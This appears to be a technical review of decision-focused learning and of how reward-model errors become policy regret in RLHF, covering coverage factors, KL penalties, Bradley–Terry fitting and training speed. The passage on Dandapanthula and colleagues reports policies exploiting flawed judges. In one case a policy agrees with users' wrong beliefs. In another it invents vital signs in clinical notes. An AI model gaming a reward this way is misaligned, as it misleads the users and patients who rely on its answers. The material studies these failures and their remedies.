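Data from very dry and very wet days therefore improve the least-squares fit if a straight line is the right model, but distort it otherwise. Liu argues more generally that turning predictions into decisions filters out information, which helps a misspecified model fit what matters for the decision but makes learning less efficient when the model is well specified.

### The statistical theory

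Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, proved when each of three approaches performs best. Their version of two-stage training first fits a model by maximum likelihood, the same principle as the Bradley–Terry loss. Integrated training picks the model parameters whose decisions would have performed best on the training data. The third approach uses no model and picks the decision that would have performed best on that data.

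When the model is well specified, the regret of all three methods shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. To compare them, Elmachtoub and colleagues multiplied regret by n and examined the distribution each method approached as n grew. Two-stage training did best, followed by integrated training and then the method without a model. This ranking holds across the whole distribution, so two-stage training is no more likely than the other two to exceed any given level of regret.

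The reason is easiest to see with a single parameter θ, whose true value is θ₀. Cost is lowest at the best decision, so near that point it curves upward like the bottom of a bowl:

regret ≈ ½ × H × (θ − θ₀)²

H, which measures how steeply the cost rises, is the same for two-stage and integrated training, so the comparison depends only on how widely each method's estimates of θ scatter around the truth. The Cramér–Rao bound implies that in large samples maximum likelihood has the smallest scatter a well-behaved estimator can achieve, so training on decisions can't improve on it.

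When the model is misspecified, the order of the methods reverses. Two-stage training converges to the parameters that bring the model's distribution closest to the true one, as measured by KL divergence. Integrated training converges to the parameters that lead to the best decisions the model allows, so it can't end up worse than two-stage training. The method without a model doesn't use the wrong assumptions, and its regret still goes to zero.

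Elmachtoub and colleagues tested this with a newsvendor who sells five products. A missed sale costs 5 and a leftover item costs 1, so with normally distributed demand the best order is the average demand plus 0.97 standard deviations. True demand averages 3 for the first product, 6 for the second and so on, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The model has one parameter, θ, and predicts average demand of θ for the first product, 2θ for the second and so on.

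In the misspecified version, the model assumes a standard deviation of 5 for the first product, falling to 1 for the fifth. With the correct θ of 3, the seller orders 7.8 units of the first product when 4.0 would be best. Integrated training can set θ below its true value to offset some of the excess. But all five products share θ, so changing it can't fix every order, and some regret remains.

With 10 to 50 data points and 50 repeats, the three methods ranked as the theory predicts in both versions. Elmachtoub and colleagues then moved the assumed standard deviations step by step toward the true ones, and the order changed gradually. Two-stage training still did best when the model was nearly right, so a small misspecification is not enough to make training on decisions better. They found the same two rankings in a portfolio problem.

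### Faster learning in linear problems

The newsvendor's cost is nonlinear in the order and demand. Two-stage training can have a larger advantage in problems where the cost is linear, such as the choice of road. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2022) showed that when the model is well specified, the regret of two-stage training can shrink at a faster rate, and not just by a constant factor.

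The rainfall example shows why. If the estimated switching point is off by δ millimeters, the van takes the wrong road on a fraction δ/6 of days and loses an average of 1.5δ minutes on those days. The regret, or average loss over all days, is therefore δ²/4 minutes, so halving the error cuts the regret to a quarter. Small prediction errors change the decision only on days when the two roads take nearly the same time. Those days are rare, and taking the wrong road on them loses little time.

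With least squares, δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If we instead choose the switching point by minimizing the decision loss directly, regret shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^(2/3), because so few days affect the choice. Eight times as much data cuts regret to an eighth of its former level with least squares, but only to a quarter with direct minimization.

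### How far the theory reaches

These results concern large samples. Elmachtoub and colleagues warn that a correct model may need so many parameters that its estimates become erratic with limited data, and a smaller, misspecified model could then do better. Their proof for two-stage training also requires a single best parameter setting. Large neural networks can usually produce the same predictions with many different settings, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them.

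A model that can't represent the true distribution favors training on decisions, however noisy or predictable the outcomes are. Mandi and colleagues cite this work in their survey when they recommend decision-focused learning wherever there is uncertainty, either because outcomes are random or because the model is imperfect. The theorem doesn't support recommending it for random outcomes alone, because two-stage training still performs better when outcomes are random and the model is well specified.

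The survey also reports that two-stage training falls further behind when the predicted quantities are correlated (Cameron et al., 2022). For example, if price and units sold tend to move in opposite directions, multiplying accurate forecasts of their averages overstates average revenue.

Choosing the data carefully can achieve much of what a decision loss does. Liu recommends collecting more examples near the point where the decision changes, since the right choice is already clear elsewhere. Suppose the company in the curved travel time example fits least squares only to days with 2 to 4 millimeters of rain. The line then reaches 29 minutes at 2.94 millimeters instead of 2.5, and the average loss falls from 7 seconds a trip to about a tenth of a second. The loss function is unchanged, but the company has to know roughly where the switching point is.

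### Mixing the two losses

Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, used the prediction loss to make training on decisions more stable. They measured the gradients of both losses on a task of dividing an advertising budget among websites. A step along one gradient would usually have made the other loss worse. The prediction gradient was also typically 10 to 1,000 times larger, so if developers simply add the two losses, the prediction loss can dominate training.

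Jeon and colleagues therefore scale both gradients to the same length and move in the direction halfway between them. The step size depends on the geometric mean of the original lengths. Since the halfway direction is never more than 90 degrees from either gradient, a small enough step doesn't increase either loss. A second version gradually reduces the influence of the prediction loss during training.

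The experiments used small neural networks on three kinds of problem, with ten runs per experiment. The table shows average regret on a scale where 0 is the best possible decision and 1 is a deliberately bad one. "Best fixed mix" is the lowest regret among five weighted sums of the two losses, which makes it look somewhat better than a mix chosen in advance.

| Task | Prediction loss only | Decision loss only | Best fixed mix | Halfway direction |
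|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing items of equal weight | 0.258 | 0.190 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| Packing items of different weights | 0.360 | 0.330 | 0.219 | 0.201 |
| Advertising budget | 0.425 | 0.163 | 0.168 | 0.102 |
| Advertising budget with 500 random click rates added | 0.577 | 0.387 | 0.338 | 0.278 |
| Portfolio | 0.515 | 0.517 | 0.509 | 0.504 |

The decision loss clearly beat the prediction loss only in the two budget tasks. In the packing tasks, results for the two pure losses varied so much between runs that the difference between them means little. The portfolio result is better read as a tie, because the gap of 0.002 is far smaller than the variation between runs, although Jeon and colleagues describe the prediction loss as the winner.

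The first row is the most surprising, because even a fixed mix with only 1% of the weight on the decision loss had a regret of 0.063, far below the regret from training on either loss alone. The prediction loss probably helps by supplying a gradient where the decision loss is flat. The mathematical guarantee for the halfway method is weaker than these results, because it only ensures that training approaches a point where no small change can improve both losses at once, and decisions at such a point could still be poor. The method also assumes exact gradients of the decision loss, which common surrogate losses don't provide.

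*TaskMet* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2023) combines the losses differently. It trains the predictor only on weighted prediction error, and an outer training loop adjusts the weights to improve the decisions made with the trained predictor. This is a form of bilevel optimization. In the rainfall example, the outer loop would learn to give more weight to errors on days with about 3 millimeters of rain.

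A predictor with no errors has zero loss under any weighting. The weights only influence which errors remain when some are unavoidable, so the predictor is still trained to match the true values.

### Altered inputs and corrupted labels

Predictions that are good only for one decision might also be fragile. *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) tested ten decision-focused methods and two-stage training on packing, portfolio and Warcraft route problems. Farhat left the training labels intact and made small, deliberately harmful changes to the inputs of trained predictors. One attack was designed to increase the prediction error and the other to increase the decision loss.

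On the packing problem, the predictors that started with the best decisions held up well against the first attack but were the most vulnerable to the second. Those that started with poor decisions showed the opposite pattern. On the portfolio and route problems, all the methods were fairly robust, and most of their predictions were close to the true values. Farhat proposes that good decisions are more vulnerable when they rest on predictions far from the truth.

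Distance from the truth can't be the whole cause, however, since doubling every prediction increases that distance without changing any decision, even on altered inputs. Robustness depends on how easily a change in the input can push the forecast across a point where the decision switches. The comparison with two-stage training is also incomplete, because Farhat tested that method against only the first attack. Two-stage training was among the more robust methods in one of the two packing tests.

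The survey by Mandi and colleagues describes two 2023 studies of corrupted labels. Kinsey and colleagues showed that an attacker can damage decision-focused predictors by tampering with their training data. Such attacks take a lot of computation, but an attacker can design them against a two-stage predictor and reuse them on a decision-focused one. Johnson-Yu and colleagues bounded how much regret can rise when the labels in use differ from those in training, and proposed training against a simulated adversary who changes the labels to do the most harm. As the survey describes them, neither result shows that decision-focused training is more sensitive to bad labels than two-stage training.

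### Environment models that feed a planner

Training a policy with a reward model is more complicated than finding the quickest road. The closest precedent is model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its environment that predicts what will happen after each action, and a planner or learning algorithm uses that model to choose actions. Developers usually train the model to predict the next state accurately and hope that good behavior follows.

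In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues found that the likelihood a model gives to observed next states doesn't always correlate with how well the agent performs. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, they altered a model so that the agent performed much worse while the likelihood stayed high.

A model can be accurate on average and still be wrong in the few situations that the agent needs to handle. As an initial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data near good courses of action. Their weighting resembles that in *TaskMet*, except that they set the weights by a rule instead of learning them from the decisions.

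In *Learning MDPs from Features*, Wang, Shah and colleagues (2021) went further and trained the predictor on the quality of the resulting policy. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task with many steps. It specifies the possible states and actions, how likely each action is to lead to each new state, and the rewards. In the tasks they studied, some of the rewards or probabilities were missing. The predictor estimated these from other features, and reinforcement learning then found a policy for the completed task. When the missing quantities are rewards, the predictor's role is very similar to that of a reward model in RLHF.

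To train the predictor, they needed to know how a change in the predicted rewards or probabilities would alter the final policy. They avoided repeating the training run for each small change by using the fact that the policy gradient is zero at the end of successful training. If the predictions change slightly, the policy must shift to bring the gradient back to zero, and differentiating this zero-gradient condition gives the size of the shift. The same principle is used to differentiate the equations that define an optimizer's best decision.

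The calculation involves a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column for every policy parameter, so a policy with a billion parameters would require a billion billion entries. Wang and colleagues estimated the derivatives from sampled trajectories and replaced the full matrix with a much more compact approximation. On three problems, including patrols to find poachers' snares and the treatment of tuberculosis patients, the decision-focused predictors generalized better to new tasks than two-stage ones. These results support the idea of training a reward predictor through the policy, but the policies tested were far smaller than a language model.

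A model trained for one goal can fail when the goal changes. If the delivery company cares only about time, decision-focused training doesn't reward a predictor for getting fuel use right. Once the company starts to count fuel too, that predictor may lead to bad decisions, whereas an accurate model of both time and fuel would still work. The survey by Mandi and colleagues describes a partial solution from Tang and Khalil (2023), who trained one predictor on several decision tasks together. This helped most when data were scarce, but it didn't train the predictor to handle tasks outside that set.

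In *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023) showed that when a reward combines several objectives, decision-focused environment models can be sensitive to changes in the weights of those objectives. A reward model fitted to one policy and one KL coefficient could have a similar weakness if developers later changed either.

Many different models lead to equally good decisions under the original reward. Their remedy is to search among these for one that also performs well when the objectives are weighted differently. In two artificial environments and two healthcare simulators, this made the models much more robust to changes in the reward without lowering performance on the original one. But developers have to specify in advance which changes the model should withstand.

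## How errors in a reward model become losses in policy quality

The delivery company can calculate the exact loss from a bad forecast because its route-finding program always returns the best route for the forecast it receives. We can do a similar calculation for language models if we assume that policy training also reaches the best policy for the reward model and the KL penalty. This assumption isolates the losses that would remain even with unlimited training. Real training can stop well short of the best policy, and some accurate reward models make training very slow.

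### The regret formula

For a single prompt, let r(y) be the reward model's score for response y, r\*(y) the ground-truth reward and π_ref the reference policy. The ground-truth value of a policy π, counting the KL penalty, is

V(π) = average of r\* under π − β × KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, find the best policy by rewriting this value. Let π\* be the policy that gives response y the probability π_ref(y) × e^(r\*(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r\*(y) = β log( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. If we substitute this for r\* in the value, the reference policy cancels:

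V(π) = β log Z − β × KL( π ‖ π\* )

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π\* is the best policy. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) derives the same policy with Lagrange multipliers.

Training on the reward model produces π_r, which has the same form with r in place of r\*. Its policy regret is therefore

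V(π\*) − V(π_r) = β × KL( π_r ‖ π\* )

When the errors are small compared with β, this is close to

variance of (r − r\*) under π_r, divided by 2β

Adding the same amount to the reward model's score for every response to a prompt doesn't change the variance. A model that scores all answers 100 points too high therefore causes no regret, although its squared error is very large. Regret comes from errors that differ between responses, so a wrong gap between two scores does harm even when their order is right. Halving all the errors cuts the regret to about a quarter, as halving the error in the switching point did in the rainfall example.

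Errors also matter in proportion to how often the trained policy gives the affected responses. Overrating a response is especially harmful because it makes the policy give that response more often. If the reward model badly underrates the best response, the trained policy almost never gives it, so the variance under that policy can be tiny while the regret is large, and the approximation fails. The exact formula that Dandapanthula and colleagues derive still holds, because it averages the variance over all the policies on a path from π_r to π\*, with the most weight on those near π_r.

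### A perfect ranking with a worse policy

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with ground-truth rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The reference policy generates each a third of the time, and β is 1. Reward model A matches the ground truth. Model B swaps the scores of the two worse responses. Model C orders every pair correctly but scores the middle response almost as high as the best.

| Reward model | Scores | Pairs in the right order | How often the policy writes each response | Average true reward | Policy regret |
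|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 3 | 3 of 3 | 4%, 11%, 84% | 2.65 | 0 |
| B | 1, 0, 3 | 2 of 3 | 11%, 4%, 84% | 2.57 | 0.07 |
| C | 0, 2.8, 3 | 3 of 3 | 3%, 44%, 54% | 2.04 | 0.33 |

Model C has perfect ranking accuracy but produces the worst policy. Its only error is on a response that its policy generates 44% of the time. Model B has two errors, but its policy generates the affected responses only 15% of the time in total. The variance approximation gives a regret of 0.08 for B and 0.40 for C, so it correctly identifies C's policy as worse, even though C's error is larger than β.

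C's average reward is 0.60 points lower than A's, but its regret is only 0.33 because its policy stays closer to the reference policy and so incurs a smaller KL penalty. For developers who care only about reward, the relevant loss is 0.60. Misra and colleagues bound this loss by twice the largest possible reward times the total variation distance between the two policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For C the distance is 0.32 and the bound is 1.94, more than three times the actual loss.

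The better model doesn't have the lower Bradley–Terry loss here either. If labelers choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes and see each pair equally often, the average loss is 0.38 for A, 0.54 for C and 0.56 for B. Equal sampling gives the pair of two worse responses as much weight in the loss as any other pair, although a good policy rarely produces either response.

Changing the data reverses this result, even with the same loss function. If the pairs consist of different responses drawn from the ideal policy, the average loss is 0.38 for B and 0.52 for C. C still has the higher ranking accuracy on these pairs, 100% against 96%. Because C orders all responses correctly, its accuracy can't fall below B's on any set of pairs.

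### When the right order is enough

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every pair correctly always picks the response with the highest ground-truth reward of the n responses. It has zero regret for this optimizer, however distorted the gaps between its scores are. In the example, best-of-2 averages 2.00 with A or C but only 1.78 with B, even though B is the better reward model for reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues note that the reward model has to be accurate on the prompts users send, because best-of-n applies it when responding to those prompts and not during training.

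This is the case for order consistency, which requires only that the score increase with the ground-truth reward. Order consistency gives some protection in reinforcement learning too. The trained policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that rises with its score. If the order is right, the factor also rises with the true reward, so the average true reward can't fall below that of the reference policy, even with a disappointing model like Model C.

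With a weaker KL penalty, the order of the scores also matters more and the gaps between them matter less. The next table shows the average true reward for several values of β. It adds model D, which is identical to C except that it scores the middle response 3.1 instead of 2.8 and so ranks it first. The reference policy has an average true reward of 1.33.

| β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
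| 10 | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 2.57 | 2.04 | 1.90 |
| 0.1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.76 | 1.54 |
| 0.01 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

At β = 0.01, the policy writes the top-scoring response almost every time, so C's narrow gap no longer matters. A small change in one score can lower the policy's quality by two points. At β = 1, the same change lowers it by only 0.14 points. The penalty makes quality change more gradually with the scores, but at β = 10 it also keeps even a perfect reward model from improving the policy much.

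B and D each rank two of the three pairs correctly, but at low β one leads to the best possible policy and the other to a policy worse than no training. With almost no penalty, only the top-ranked response has to be right. Ranking accuracy averages over all pairs, and when there are many candidates, most pairs don't include the top response.

A reward model that ranked all responses correctly would be enough for best-of-n sampling and for training with a very weak KL penalty, but real reward models make ranking errors. At ordinary values of the penalty coefficient β, the policy also depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which can be wrong even when the ranking is perfect.

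### Errors on responses that the data rarely contain

Developers measure a reward model's error on a dataset of responses, often sampled from the reference policy or other models, but regret depends on the responses that the trained policy writes. Low error on the dataset doesn't guarantee low regret, because training can make rare responses common.

Dandapanthula and colleagues show this with a simple model. In one version, the reference policy writes a good response 99% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time. The ground-truth reward is 0 for good responses and −1 for bad ones, but the reward model gives bad ones +1. Its mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is only 0.04. It also agrees with the ground truth on 98% of random pairs of these responses, counting ties as agreement, as Razin and colleagues do when they define accuracy. The trained policy writes a bad response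 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1.

Coverage describes how well the data represent the responses that matter. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

policy regret ≤ coverage factor × variance of (r − r\*) on the data / (2β)

The coverage factor is the largest ratio of a response's probability under a policy to its probability in the data, taken over all responses and all policies on the path between π_r and π\*. In the example with β = 0.1, it is about 100, because the bad response goes from 1% of the data to nearly all of the policy's output. The bound is then about 20, far above the actual regret of 1.45. So a high bound doesn't prove that a reward model is dangerous to optimize, although a low one can show that it is safe.

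*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) gives a related bound that comes closer. The difference between a policy's apparent value under the reward model and its true value is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data times a different coverage factor, which averages the squared probability ratios instead of taking the largest. In the example, the bound is about 0.2 × 10, or 2. This is almost exact, because the trained policy appears to earn nearly +1 but really earns nearly −1. The paper also splits the coverage factor into one part for changes in the prompts and another for changes in the policy. A reward model can therefore become less reliable when new users bring different prompts, even if the policy doesn't change.

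Better proofs can't remove the coverage factor without further assumptions about the errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers all the ground-truth rewards within a given average error of the reward model. Under the worst of them, a policy's value is lower than the reward model's estimate by exactly that error times a coverage factor. This worst case concentrates the error on the responses that the policy has made most common relative to the data. Real errors could be spread more evenly, but training favors responses that the reward model overrates.

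Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on trivia questions in which the user first states a wrong belief. A language model could give only the correct answer or the user's. The same model, with a separate prompt, acted as the judge and rewarded agreement with the user. Before optimization, the model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. They calculated that the optimal policy for this judge, with a β of 0.25 in the notation used here, would give it 37.7% of the time.

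They then corrected the judge's scores wherever they had a true label. With 256 labels on answers sampled from the original model, the error rate stayed above 33%, because 97% of the samples were correct answers, which gave no information about the judge's mistake. They also sampled from the policy already optimized against the judge, with extra weight on its less likely answers. About half of these samples were wrong answers, and 256 labels brought the error rate down to 2.1%.

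A more realistic test gave similar results. One model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical visits, and a larger model judged them for completeness, which rewarded invented vital signs. Another model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labeled notes. Training then raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the original policy, but lowered it to 1.0% when they came from the reweighted samples. The labels came from a stronger language model rather than physicians, so they are only a substitute for the ground truth.

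### What the KL penalty can and cannot prevent

The KL penalty limits how common a rare response can become. If a prompt's highest and lowest scores differ by R, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by at most e^(R/β). For a range of 3, this limit is about 20 at β = 1 and about ten trillion at β = 0.1. The penalty therefore keeps the coverage factor small only when β is large compared with the range of scores.

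A KL penalty offers little protection when reward scores have no practical limit. Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1,000 to a worthless response that the reference policy writes once in a billion times. A policy that writes this response 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains 10 points of average score. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.15, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of how much more common the response has become. The average score can therefore rise without limit while the policy gets slightly worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) states in its subtitle that KL regularization does not mitigate "heavy-tailed" errors, meaning errors whose extreme values are too common relative to their size. Clipping the scores would remove the extreme values, but errors inside the allowed range would remain.

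### When Bradley–Terry training finds the right policy

If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with the ground-truth reward as the hidden score, the best possible fit reproduces every true difference in reward. It therefore leads to the best policy, with zero regret, even though the loss takes no account of the policy.

How quickly the regret shrinks with limited data depends on coverage. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) studied a two-stage procedure in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. Developers first collect preferences on the reference policy's responses, fit a reward model and train an intermediate policy. They then collect more preferences on that policy's responses and refit the reward model on all the data.

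Zhao and colleagues show that the regret is at most the average squared reward error divided by β, with the average taken under a policy between the trained and ideal ones. Because the error is squared, halving an already small target regret takes about twice as much data in the second stage. Earlier analyses, which didn't use the effect of the KL penalty, required quadrupling the data. The first stage needs enough data to make up for poor coverage, but that amount barely depends on the target.

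These guarantees assume that some setting of the reward model's parameters matches the ground truth, and that an optimizer finds both the best fit and the best policy. The amount of data needed can also grow exponentially with the range of rewards, because when one response is much better than another, nearly everyone chooses it, and the labels contain little information about the size of the gap. A reward gap of 3 gives the better response 95% of the votes and a gap of 4 gives it 98%, but gaps of 8 and 9 both give it more than 99.9%.

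The result agrees with theory from operations research, in which maximum likelihood performs best if the model is well specified. It gives developers no reason to replace the Bradley–Terry loss unless people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model can't represent their preferences, or the data are too scarce or badly distributed.

### When people choose differently

Some departures from the Bradley–Terry model are harmless. If people are more consistent than the model assumes, and respond to each gap in reward as though it were twice as large, the learned scores double. This has the same effect as halving β, so developers can undo it by doubling β.

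Perfectly consistent labelers cause a bigger problem. If everyone always picks the better response, the labels show only the order of the responses, and models A and C fit them equally well once we multiply their scores by a large enough number. Disagreement among labelers carries information about the gaps in quality, but according to the survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many prominent developers discard it by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice.

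People may also judge behavior by something other than the reward it earned. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) studied comparisons between short segments of behavior, which researchers usually assume people make by total reward within each segment. In one example, a car speeds toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first segment has the higher total because only the scrape has been penalized so far. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second because the driver made the right decisions. Fitting a reward model under the usual assumption would treat this preference as evidence that scraping a wall earns more reward than driving toward one.

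"Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions" proposes that people choose between two segments of behavior by comparing each segment's regret, meaning how far it falls short of optimal decisions. This is separate from policy regret. If people choose this way and the learning method assumes it, unlimited comparisons identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The usual assumption is that people compare each segment's total reward. A method that assumes this can fail to identify such a function even when people do compare totals, for example when their choices contain no randomness or when each segment is a single step. In a grid-world task, the regret model predicted people's preferences better than the total-reward model and led to policies that matched their interests better. It does assume that people can recognize a good decision, which is less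 likely on tasks they don't understand.

The two assumptions coincide when both segments start from the same state, run to the end and involve no chance events. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the task ends with the answer. The problem Knox and colleagues found therefore matters more when comparing unfinished work, or single turns in a longer conversation, where a response may be valuable for what it makes possible later.

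Disagreement between people affects complete answers too. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Bradley–Terry reward model that can give every response any score, and has unlimited data, ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is its average share of the votes against the other responses in the comparison set. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer a concise answer to a detailed one and a detailed one to a joke, while the other 40% put the detailed answer first, the joke second and the concise answer last. The detailed answer gets 40% of the votes against the concise one and 100% against the joke, for an average of 70%. The concise answer gets 60% against each. The reward model therefore ranks the detailed answer first, although most labelers prefer the concise one.

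If labelers never see the joke, the concise answer comes first. It also comes first under majority voting, because a majority prefers it to each of the other two responses. The order of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses are in the dataset, even with unlimited data. Which order is right depends on how strongly each group feels, which can't be determined from vote shares. If everyone prefers one response by 0.45 points, it gets 61% of the votes under the Bradley–Terry model. It gets the same 61% if half the people prefer it by 3 points and the other half prefer its rival by 1, but the average gap is then 1 point. Designers who want to raise average satisfaction need the average gap for the regret formula, and they can't calculate it from these votes.

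A reward model that can't set each response's score independently can rank responses wrongly even when all labelers agree. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about models that compute the score as a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. For the Bradley–Terry loss and many others, the best-fitting model can reverse a preference that every labeler shares. All the comparisons share the same weights, so the weights that minimize the loss may misrank a unanimous pair if they widen the score gaps on pairs that affect the loss more.

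## Why an accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly

The regret formula describes the policy that training would reach with unlimited time. Developers usually stop long before that, often after a few passes over the prompts, partly to avoid overoptimization. Their final policy depends on how fast training improves it as well as on the policy that unlimited training would reach, and ranking accuracy doesn't measure the speed of improvement.

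When training stops early, an imperfect reward model can produce a better policy than the ground-truth reward would in the same time. Policy regret is then negative, which can't happen with an optimizer that always fully maximizes its reward.

### How low variance flattens the objective

The simplest case to analyze is a tabular policy. It stores a separate number, called a logit, for every response to every prompt, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Without a KL penalty, policy gradient training changes the logit of response y at the speed

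π(y) × ( r(y) − average score )

A response's logit changes faster when the response is likely and when its score is far from the average. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the logits barely change. The squared slope of the objective is the sum of the squares of these rates of change. Since no probability is greater than one, this sum can't exceed the reward variance, which is the average of (r(y) − average score)² over the policy's responses.

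Suppose the policy starts out writing the polite and the rude email equally often, and two reward models both correctly score the polite one higher. The first model scores them 2.0 and 1.0, so the reward variance is 0.25. The second scores them 1.01 and 1.00, so the variance is 0.000025, and the policy takes 100 times as long to reach the point where it writes the polite email 90% of the time.

Multiplying every score by 100 would fix this example. It doesn't help a reward model whose scores spread widely on some prompts and narrowly on others, because a multiplier large enough for the narrow prompts can make training unstable on the wide ones. Razin and colleagues add that real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. When the scores barely differ, noise can dominate the estimate, and a multiplier amplifies the noise too. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change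 the overall pattern.

They prove that the same problem affects ordinary language models, which write one token at a time. The time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least

constant × ( average reward variance )^(−1/3)

The variance is measured on the initial policy's responses and averaged over all the training prompts. Cutting this average to a thousandth raises the minimum time tenfold. The limit applies to the ground-truth reward as well as to the reward model's own score, with or without a KL penalty. To prove it, Razin and colleagues show that low variance keeps the higher derivatives small as well as the gradient. Otherwise, a gradient that starts small might grow quickly after a few steps. For tabular policies their exponent is −1/2, which the two emails match exactly, since a ten-thousandth of the variance means 100 times the training time.

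This is only a lower limit on training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. The constant in the limit also depends on how sensitive the model's logits are to changes in its parameters. In theory, this sensitivity could grow during training and make up for low variance.

Developers can also raise the variance by choosing different prompts. When a program marks each answer right or wrong, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers. It is highest when the policy succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. In *MMR1*, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore sample prompts more often if the policy solves them about half the time. They also prove that if the squared gradient is at least proportional to the variance, so is the expected gain from one training step.

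### Accurate but slow, inaccurate but fast

A reward model with perfect ranking accuracy can still train a policy arbitrarily slowly. This happens if it gives nearly equal scores to all the responses that the policy is likely to write, so any large differences in score involve responses that the policy almost never writes.

Razin and colleagues compare this model with one that scores a single good response much higher than the others and ranks the rest in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, the second model may rank as few as 0.2% of pairs correctly. Training is still fast because the good response scores far above the average, so its probability grows rapidly. If the KL penalty is weak, training time is at most proportional to 1 divided by that response's initial probability. The full theorem covers nearly every combination of accuracies, so both fast and slow reward models exist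 at almost any level of accuracy.

The best reward model can also depend on the policy. Suppose a programming question has two equally good answers, one in Python and one in JavaScript. One reward model gives a high score only to the Python answer, and another only to the JavaScript answer. A policy that already writes some Python but almost no JavaScript learns quickly from the first and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that writes some JavaScript but almost no Python. In the proof, all the policies start with the same average ground-truth reward, so the difference in speed doesn't come from one being more capable.

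These two results hold for tabular policies, in which making one response more likely has no direct effect on similar responses. They also assume exact gradients, computed over every possible response. Language models generalize between responses and learn from samples, so experiments are needed to show whether the same thing happens in practice.

### Six reward models and one small policy

Razin and colleagues ran their main test on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They relabeled UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with pairs of responses, with ArmoRM's preferences. They used about 33,000 examples to train reward models and the prompts from another 8,300 for policy gradient training with RLOO.

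They trained five reward models with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the initial policy instead of the original dataset. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which keeps the ranking perfect but almost removes the gaps between scores on those prompts. For comparison, they also trained the policy on ArmoRM itself.

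| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, on-policy pairs | Accuracy, dataset pairs | Place by true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.63 | 66% | 63% | 3rd |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% | 2nd |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% | 1st |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% | 4th |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% | 6th |
| Constructed (scores shrunk on half the prompts) | 0.11 | 100% | 100% | 5th |
| Ground truth (ArmoRM) | 0.26 | 100% | 100% | not ranked |

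The last column shows the gain in ground-truth reward after one epoch, which in Razin and colleagues' software covers half of the prompts. They report rank correlations instead of each model's place, but only one order of the six models fits all the correlations. The reward model trained only on dataset pairs came last, although it was the most accurate of the five trained models on such pairs.

Reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true gain, and on-policy accuracy had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of pairs, had the highest correlation, 0.94. This fits the theory, since a policy needs wide gaps between rewards to move quickly and correct gaps to move in the right direction.

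The result is based on only six data points, and the sixth, a constructed model, influences it heavily. The five trained models have exactly the same order by variance as by on-policy accuracy, so they can't show which of the two matters. Without the sixth, both would have a rank correlation of 0.6 with the true gain. The sixth is also unusual, because training on it is much like training on the ground truth with half of the prompts left out. GRPO divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which would mostly cancel the change used to construct this model.

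Razin and colleagues divided each model's scores by their standard deviation over all responses to all prompts, which made the total variance 1 for every model. The variance in the table is therefore the share that lies between responses to the same prompt. ArmoRM's figure of 0.26 means that about three quarters of its variance was between prompts, which has no bearing on which response to a given prompt is better. A reward model can score low on this measure simply because its average score differs a lot from one prompt to the next.

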